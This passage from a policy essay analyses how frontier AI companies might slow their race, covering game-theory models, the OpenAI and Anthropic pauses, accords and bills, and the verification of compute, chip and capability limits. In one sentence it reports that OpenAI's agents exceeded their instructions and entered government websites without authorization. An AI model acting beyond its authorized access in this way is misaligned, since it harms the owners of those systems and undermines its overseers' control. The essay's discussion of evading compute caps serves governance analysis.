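For a small slowdown by one company, Gan finds that the rivals slow down if

prize ÷ what each survivor gets anyway > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is below that number. N is the number of companies. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times what each survivor gets, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's own numbers are exactly on the boundary for three companies, so the rivals ignore a small step by Alder and slow down only after a large one.

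#### When stopping could make things worse

In Gan's model any company can cause the catastrophe, so Alder always removes some danger by slowing down. The result could be different if the danger depended mainly on who won. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, imagines a company that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it develops AI quickly, but a 60 percent chance if someone else does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

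The argument depends on the company being right that it is the most careful one. Several companies can each believe this, and then none of them will stop.

### Why a shared promise may not hold

The companies could instead promise one another to keep to the best common pace. Gan thinks this would fail because a secret head start would be as tempting as under a common rule, but nobody would enforce the promise.

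In Gan's model, companies choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish cheating, so a voluntary pace can last if the danger is great enough and cheating soon becomes visible.

Anthropic has asked for similar conditions. In June it said a pause would need the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Tech Trenches objects that a company never has to keep a promise like this, because at least one rival will always refuse. That objection is fair if companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a conditional promise is useful because each company is only waiting for evidence that the others will slow down.

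### Two companies that slowed down

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Beaumont (2026) quotes the company in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On September 28, OpenAI also announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

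OpenAI gave up a product launch but still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). The day after the announcement, it presented several new products at its developer conference. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, while Sam Altman said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

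Two months later, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

#### What rivals did meanwhile

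Neither company's rivals stopped releasing models. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the day news of OpenAI's cancellation broke, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* (2026). It had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier, which was ten days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. Google finished its run of Gemini 4 releases on November 18 with a model that it said ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker.

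We can't tell from these launches whether rivals speed up when one company slows down. Anthropic must have prepared Sonnet 5.5 well before it could have known about the cancellation, and Google's last launch came before Amodei's announcement. To test Gan's prediction, we would need to know whether a rival changed its research spending or launch dates after learning of a pause.

#### Six weeks or three days

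Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The group's model simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Its estimate is small because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its other research. Staff can keep testing designs with the models they have, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they learned after November. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study waiting periods and gives a similar explanation for the short delays it found.

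Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because delaying one training run may hurt a company badly and gain very little time. Anthropic could lose customers and a good part of its lead if it went six weeks without a new model, while dangerous systems would arrive only a few days later.

The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time well, for example to improve its security. If better security stops a rival from stealing the model's weights, it protects both the public and Anthropic's lead, even if it doesn't postpone anything.

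#### A pause nobody else can see

Outsiders cannot confirm how long the delay was. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

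Some evidence suggests the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors, in its October 26 filing to go public, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches believes something was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Another commenter thinks an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

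Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV. The rise is less informative about investors' reaction to it than it first appeared, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy it, according to Tech Trenches.

A rival has even more reason than the public to want proof of a pause. Unless Birch can tell whether Alder has paused, it can't safely slow down in response. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions by individual companies.

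### The letter, the accord and the bills

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly say they can't safely slow the race on their own. Several measures from 2026 try to cover more than one company. They differ in whom they bind and whether they limit speed.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it limit the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|
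| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI, by its own choice | Yes, until OpenAI ends it |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic, by its own choice | Only for one training run |
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | No, but it asks for tools that could |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies, without penalties | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | American developers, if passed | Only by blocking dangerous models |
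| MONITOR Act (bill) | American developers, if passed | It requires approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | American developers, if passed | Yes, if the government uses the power |

#### What the employees asked for

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, by the day after its publication. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary.

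The letter therefore does not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI's response, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was similarly cautious. The company said it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so.

This modest request could still matter if companies are in a stag hunt, because a reliable way to check on one another might be enough for them to cooperate.

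#### What the accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has broader support from company leaders, but it doesn't mention speed. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
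- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results

The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

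Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord, although Expansión reports that neither had accepted the call to slow down. The accord may have attracted so many companies partly because it did not require them to slow down.

Gan's model suggests that faster capability research would offset some of the benefit of the audits. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the companies kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each company would find speed less dangerous and raise the share of compute it uses for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent.

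The model does not estimate how well the audits would work. The audits could also help with a later agreement on speed, if auditors already working inside the companies could check how fast each company is moving. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals might learn nothing from them.

#### What Congress has proposed

A law could bind every American developer, including those that refuse to make voluntary commitments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

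Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like other limits on release, this would let a company use the model internally while it waited, unless the government blocked that too.

The SAFE AI Act goes the furthest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The last measure makes it the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. But the act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole takeoff period at full speed in Gan's scenario.

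### Antitrust law and regulatory capture

American companies may need the government's help to slow down, even if they all want to. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies that agree to hold back products can harm their customers. Alder can delay a model on its own, but if Alder and Birch agree to delay their models, a court could treat this as an agreement not to compete. Amodei writes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

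Antitrust law leaves some room for companies to cooperate. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which certain joint ventures and work on common standards are judged by the "rule of reason", which means weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Gan thinks it makes sense to distinguish standards for safety or pace from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A common pace would leave more compute for customers at each level of capability, but they would wait longer for better models. The racing model contains no prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

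The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A law that set the pace would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

Critics also worry that such laws invite regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, for example by making it too expensive for new competitors to enter the market. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's November plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that leading companies can afford large teams of lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He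 also thinks Amodei says too little about how to control the officials who would enforce them.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere. The article also cites a critic who agrees that the employees are sincere but calls the company hypocritical for continuing to build what it warns about. People can benefit from a rule they sincerely believe in, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule would burden. A waiting period for frontier models would mostly burden the companies that make them, while expensive paperwork for every developer would mostly hurt small ones.

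Regulatory capture could even slow the race by leaving fewer competitors, since two companies race less intensely than three in Gan's model. But customers might then pay higher prices, and a few companies would have more power, so a rule that slows the race could still be a bad one.

### What Washington and Beijing say

A rule that bound every American company would still not bind Chinese developers, and neither government has agreed to slow down. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal even though Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump later softened his tone somewhat, saying in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But two weeks later he told foreign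 leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Alberto writes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's plan combines cooperation on safety with continued export controls, so the Chinese objections may be partly about the controls rather than a slower pace.

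The two governments have taken small steps toward cooperation, but these don't commit anyone to a slower pace. Amodei praises the White House for moving toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China's top diplomat also said that Beijing is speeding up the creation of a global organization for AI cooperation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

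An American rule could still reduce the chance of catastrophe even if China didn't adopt it. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Gan's best common rule with at most 12 months of delay leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 57 percent when one company almost stops its capability research for years.

Whether 12 months is enough depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, so very low risk probably requires an international agreement. He would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. TheZvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, which would leave more time for negotiations.

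## Counting compute and chips

An agreement to slow down has to state how much each side may have or do, in a unit the other side can check. Governments faced this problem with warships and missiles long before AI. Their agreements limited whatever was counted, but governments then competed in areas the limits didn't cover.

### Warships and missile launchers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by weight. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each in total and Japan 315,000, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. It capped each cruiser, a smaller warship, at 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could build. The navies then competed to build cruisers as close to 10,000 tons as they could, until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total weight of cruisers too. Designers used welding and lighter engines to fit more fighting power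 into each ton. Rivals could not weigh a ship from outside, and Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers exceeded the limit.

The SALT I arms agreements of 1972 limited American and Soviet launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. Satellites could count launchers, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the two countries checked some of their treaties using only satellites and, presumably, spies. But satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the Soviet SS-18 eventually carried up to ten. A country with 1,000 launchers could therefore go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement.

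The United States began deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, before SALT I limited launchers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that the United States and the Soviet Union both added warheads to hit more targets efficiently. The limit on launchers gave them no reason to stop. Later treaties limited warheads as well, and the last one, New START, expired in February 2026.

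Both limits had some effect. The naval treaty ended an expensive race in battleships, and the number of launchers stopped growing. But the easiest thing to count is often easy to replace with something else. In AI, the things that could be counted include the compute used to train models, the chips, the electricity they use, and the compute used to run finished models.

### Training FLOP

Laws usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include two ways to estimate this total. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. The architecture-based approach calculates the total from the model's design. For a typical language model, this is about six times the number of weights times the number of words or word fragments in the training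 data.

Suppose Alder trains a model on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips rarely reach full speed during training. The run would use 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips averaged 40 percent of full speed, and 0.91 × 10^26 if they averaged 35 percent. If the legal threshold were 10^26, whether the law applied would depend on Alder's estimate of its chips' average speed.

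Outsiders can't directly measure the compute used to train a model, so regulators rely on the developer to report it. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or is expected to, and must explain how it made its estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

#### What the thresholds trigger

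The main laws with FLOP thresholds impose duties on developers and don't cap training.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notifying the Commission and addressing risks of large-scale harm | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents | In force |
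| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties to California's | Signed, then amended in March 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits | Signed, with most duties starting in 2028 |

The lower European threshold applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine developers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

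In California, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) does not stop a developer from training a model of any size. Illinois comes closest to a prohibition. Before final passage, the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* barred large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they had a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. Alder could meet the disclosure duty with paperwork, and the duty starts in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

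CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers US state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The federal government has not set a compute threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a recent executive order set up a voluntary system for frontier models and left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

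Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some critics of the law fear companies will train models just below 10^26 FLOP to avoid its duties. Staying below the threshold would evade a disclosure law, but a cap would require it. The duties are much less burdensome than giving up a stronger model, so they probably have little effect on how large a model a leading company trains. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

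### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding better training methods, so the same number of operations produces a stronger model each year. As a rough guide to the rate, Amodei estimated in 2025 that the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of four each year. Part of that fall may come from cheaper chips, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar buys about 49 percent more chip performance each year. If so, better methods account for about a 2.7-fold yearly improvement (4 divided by 1.49).

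Suppose a law caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP. The next table shows how many FLOP a developer would need with today's methods to match the best model the cap allows.

| Years after the cap starts | If methods improve 2.7-fold a year | If methods improve fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 16 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 20 × 10^26 | 64 × 10^26 |

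To keep models at the same level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. The cap would have to fall to 10^25 in about 20 months at the fourfold rate, or in about 28 months at the 2.7-fold rate. Baker recommends updating thresholds in this way, but a lower cap is harder to enforce because more companies have enough chips to break it.

A fixed cap would still slow progress a great deal. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with better methods, that growth multiplies what a training run can achieve by about 13 to 20 times a year. A cap would leave only the 2.7-fold or fourfold yearly improvement from better methods. Measured in doublings, it would remove between half and two-thirds of the growth.

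This calculation assumes that methods improve at the same rate under the cap, but they could improve faster or slower. A cap on single runs would not restrict most experiments, and a developer could use its spare chips to look for better methods. A cap on all research compute might slow that search. The current rate could also be higher than Amodei's estimate, given the recent speedup that METR found at Anthropic.

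A cap on training FLOP could also make it harder for rivals to monitor each other, because satellites can detect a new data center but not a better training method. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing in secret is advantageous because rivals take time to notice a speedup. If a cap made secret methods the main way to get ahead, it could lengthen that lag.

### Work that a training count misses

The compute a model uses to reason before it replies doesn't count as training. Alder could train a model just under the cap and then make it more capable by using ten times as much compute on each difficult request.

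A developer can also start from an existing model and train it further. California adds the compute used for the new training to that of the original run. The EU's rule is looser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If Birch had trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Alder could add another 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. The rule spares small companies that adapt a model for their own use, but the same exemption in a cap would let developers build a model past the limit in steps.

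Distillation also makes compute counts less reliable, because a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers gains some of the larger model's abilities with far less compute. Unless the law also counts the larger model's compute, a developer can stay under the cap while benefiting from a training run far above it.

Splitting a training run between data centers makes it harder to detect but doesn't change the number of operations. Under the same 40 percent assumption, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest data center Epoch AI knows of, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle finish the run in about two days. Six sites with 5,000 H100s each would take a little over three months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that a country trying to break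 an agreement would split its training this way, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count than operations because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Outsiders can already estimate how many exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. At the explorer's launch, the estimated total was equivalent in computing capacity to more than 15 million H100 chips.

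A treaty has to convert every chip to a standard one because newer chips do more work. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter, with twice the total computing capacity. Under a treaty that counted all chips equally, Google could have gained about a fifth more capacity per chip in three months without using more of its allowance.

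The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. At this rate, a cap on the total stock would start restricting supply soon after it took effect, while a cap on new sales would let the stock keep growing.

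Most of these chips are in the United States and China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. An agreement between the two governments could cover more than four-fifths of that compute.

Developers could get around a chip count by hiding chips or renting them in a country outside the agreement. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000. That many H100s would be a tiny part of the world's supply, but they could do 10^26 operations in less than six weeks, which would be enough to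 break a cap set at that level.

Manufacturers could also design chips that perform well in ways the conversion doesn't count, much as Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the first American export controls.

### Data-center power

A limit on electricity doesn't require identifying each chip. Large data centers need power lines, cooling equipment and often their own generators, and outsiders can see much of this. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* used thousands of satellite images to estimate that American data centers have 65 gigawatts of capacity in operation and 58 under construction. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at about 10 gigawatts.

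Those figures include data centers that do ordinary computing, and a satellite image can't show what the machines inside are doing. A power cap would also allow more computing as chips became more efficient. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study that found energy efficiency improving about 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the same power supports twice as much computing after about two years and four months. If training methods also improve 2.7-fold a year, the two gains multiply, and a fixed amount of power becomes about 3.6 times as useful for training each year.

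A few states have begun to limit data centers, which may become the first real test of this kind of restriction. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on data centers, and these states have 41 percent of planned American capacity. Most of the pledges would affect only projects that have not started construction. Developers would keep the large data centers they already have, so a pause could protect the leaders' advantage while slowing everyone's growth. It would also give companies a reason to build elsewhere.

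### Compute for running models

As more compute shifts from training models to running them, a limit might need to cover both. A regulator could count the chip time a developer uses to answer requests, or the number of agents its chips can support at once. The developer and its cloud provider have the records, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a group of chips was serving customers, generating training data or running experiments. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent rule depends on that distinction.

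Ordinary measures of compute can also underestimate how many agents a stock of chips can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all AI chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold by mid-2025. Total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while total peak speed on a standard type of arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute, as measured by peak speed, could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

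The difference arises because running an agent depends heavily on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Li's index assumes that each agent keeps about 262,000 word fragments of earlier work in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the research, reports that an Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this index, but a much smaller advantage in peak speed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, provided 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents but only half of its peak computing speed.

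The 4.6-fold figure has a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1 and describes the hardware's potential rather than actual performance. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300 chips reached about half the speed the index predicted. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next generation should offer about 2.2 times the capacity per chip rather than eight times.

Regulators could use a better unit than raw compute, such as the number of agents a system can run per megawatt while still responding fast enough for users. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures this, but the result depends on the model and software as well as the chips, so a regulator would have to keep repeating the test. A fixed limit also becomes looser as models improve. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending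 on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed budget would buy nine times as much work of the same quality a year later.

### How inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart think that governments should track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centers. Their approach has three main steps:

1. Each country declares its chips and where they are. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

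2. Inspectors exclude sites that could not contribute to a large training run.

3. The remaining sites keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors check samples of it, for example by repeating some of the work in a data center that both countries trust, until too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

The last step is difficult when the cap is low compared with the available hardware. Over 90 days, a site the size of Colossus 2 has 135 million chip-days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 2.9 million of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for almost 98 percent of the site's chip time. For a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents over a full year, they would have to leave less than about 0.05 percent unexplained. A cap ten times higher would allow ten times as much unexplained time, but also much stronger models.

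Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. The next table gives their judgments from late 2024.

| Method | How ready it was |
|---|---|
| Counting declared chips in person and watching them with cameras | Possible immediately, if countries allow access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Likely to work, with strong precedents |
| Limiting data flow between groups of chips, so they can run models but not train large ones together | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
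| A tamper-resistant processor that checks what each chip is doing | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Chips that prove their own location | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeating samples of work in a data center that both sides trust | Needs a facility that both sides believe won't leak secrets |

Servers around the world could check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine reply in its place.

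#### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism about inspections. Baker found that the strongest systems in wide use had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. These systems combined each country's declarations with regular inspections and other sources, such as satellites and tips from intelligence agencies.

Early inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty focused on sites that countries had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centers would have the same weakness, and smuggled chips would make it worse.

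Inspectors of AI chips would also have to check how the chips are being used, which is harder to see than a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, one banned and one allowed, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A chip looks the same whether it is running models for customers or training a forbidden one, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that simple signs such as power use would reliably reveal the difference if a government were trying to hide it.

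Secrecy is another obstacle, because companies don't want inspectors to see their models or training methods. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear forces and even told each other where their weapons bases were. Baker thinks checking AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspections if the methods used protected company secrets. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centers would be similar to or lower than what countries already accept for nuclear sites.

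Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly if they later decide to. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The reporting duties in Europe and California could provide a similar start. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It must also consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify which models the definition covers.

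## Counting capability

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet they were below the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10^25 FLOP. Regulators could instead limit capability directly, but they would need a unit for measuring it.

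### What a usable unit needs

A good unit for a capability limit would have five properties:

- **Comparable.** A given score means the same thing at Alder as at Birch.
- **Early.** A developer learns its score before it crosses the limit, while stopping is still cheap.
- **Hard to game.** A developer can't make a model look weaker without making it less useful. Companies normally exaggerate what their models can do, but under a limit they would have a reason to understate it.
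- **Tied to danger.** A model with a higher score can do more harm.
- **Additive.** A regulator can add up the scores of many copies, or many companies, to get a meaningful total, as it roughly can with chips.

No measure of capability can be added up across models. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A strong model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the attack 82 percent of the time. A weak model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a thousand copies of the weak model each try once, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1 percent.

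If the attack took only five steps, the weak model would succeed once in 32 attempts, and a thousand copies would almost certainly produce at least one success. The strong model would succeed 95 percent of the time. So a thousand weak copies are slightly better than one strong model at the short task and nearly useless at the long one. If someone could check each step separately, the copies could complete the long task by retrying each step until one copy got it right.

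The number of copies therefore can't be converted into ability at a fixed rate. The calculation also assumes that the copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one model often fail in the same way. A government could give a country a budget of chips, but to restrict capability it would have to limit how capable each model is and count the copies separately.

### How perplexity works

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared unit on November 22, 2026, in the post where OpenAI published its own scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

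Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, we take the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next, and then take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Suppose a model gave the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent:

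−ln(0.50) = 0.69

−ln(0.25) = 1.39

−ln(0.80) = 0.22

log-perplexity = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 = 0.77

The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so on average the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Reversing the calculation turns OpenAI's scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the correct token:

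| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

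Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

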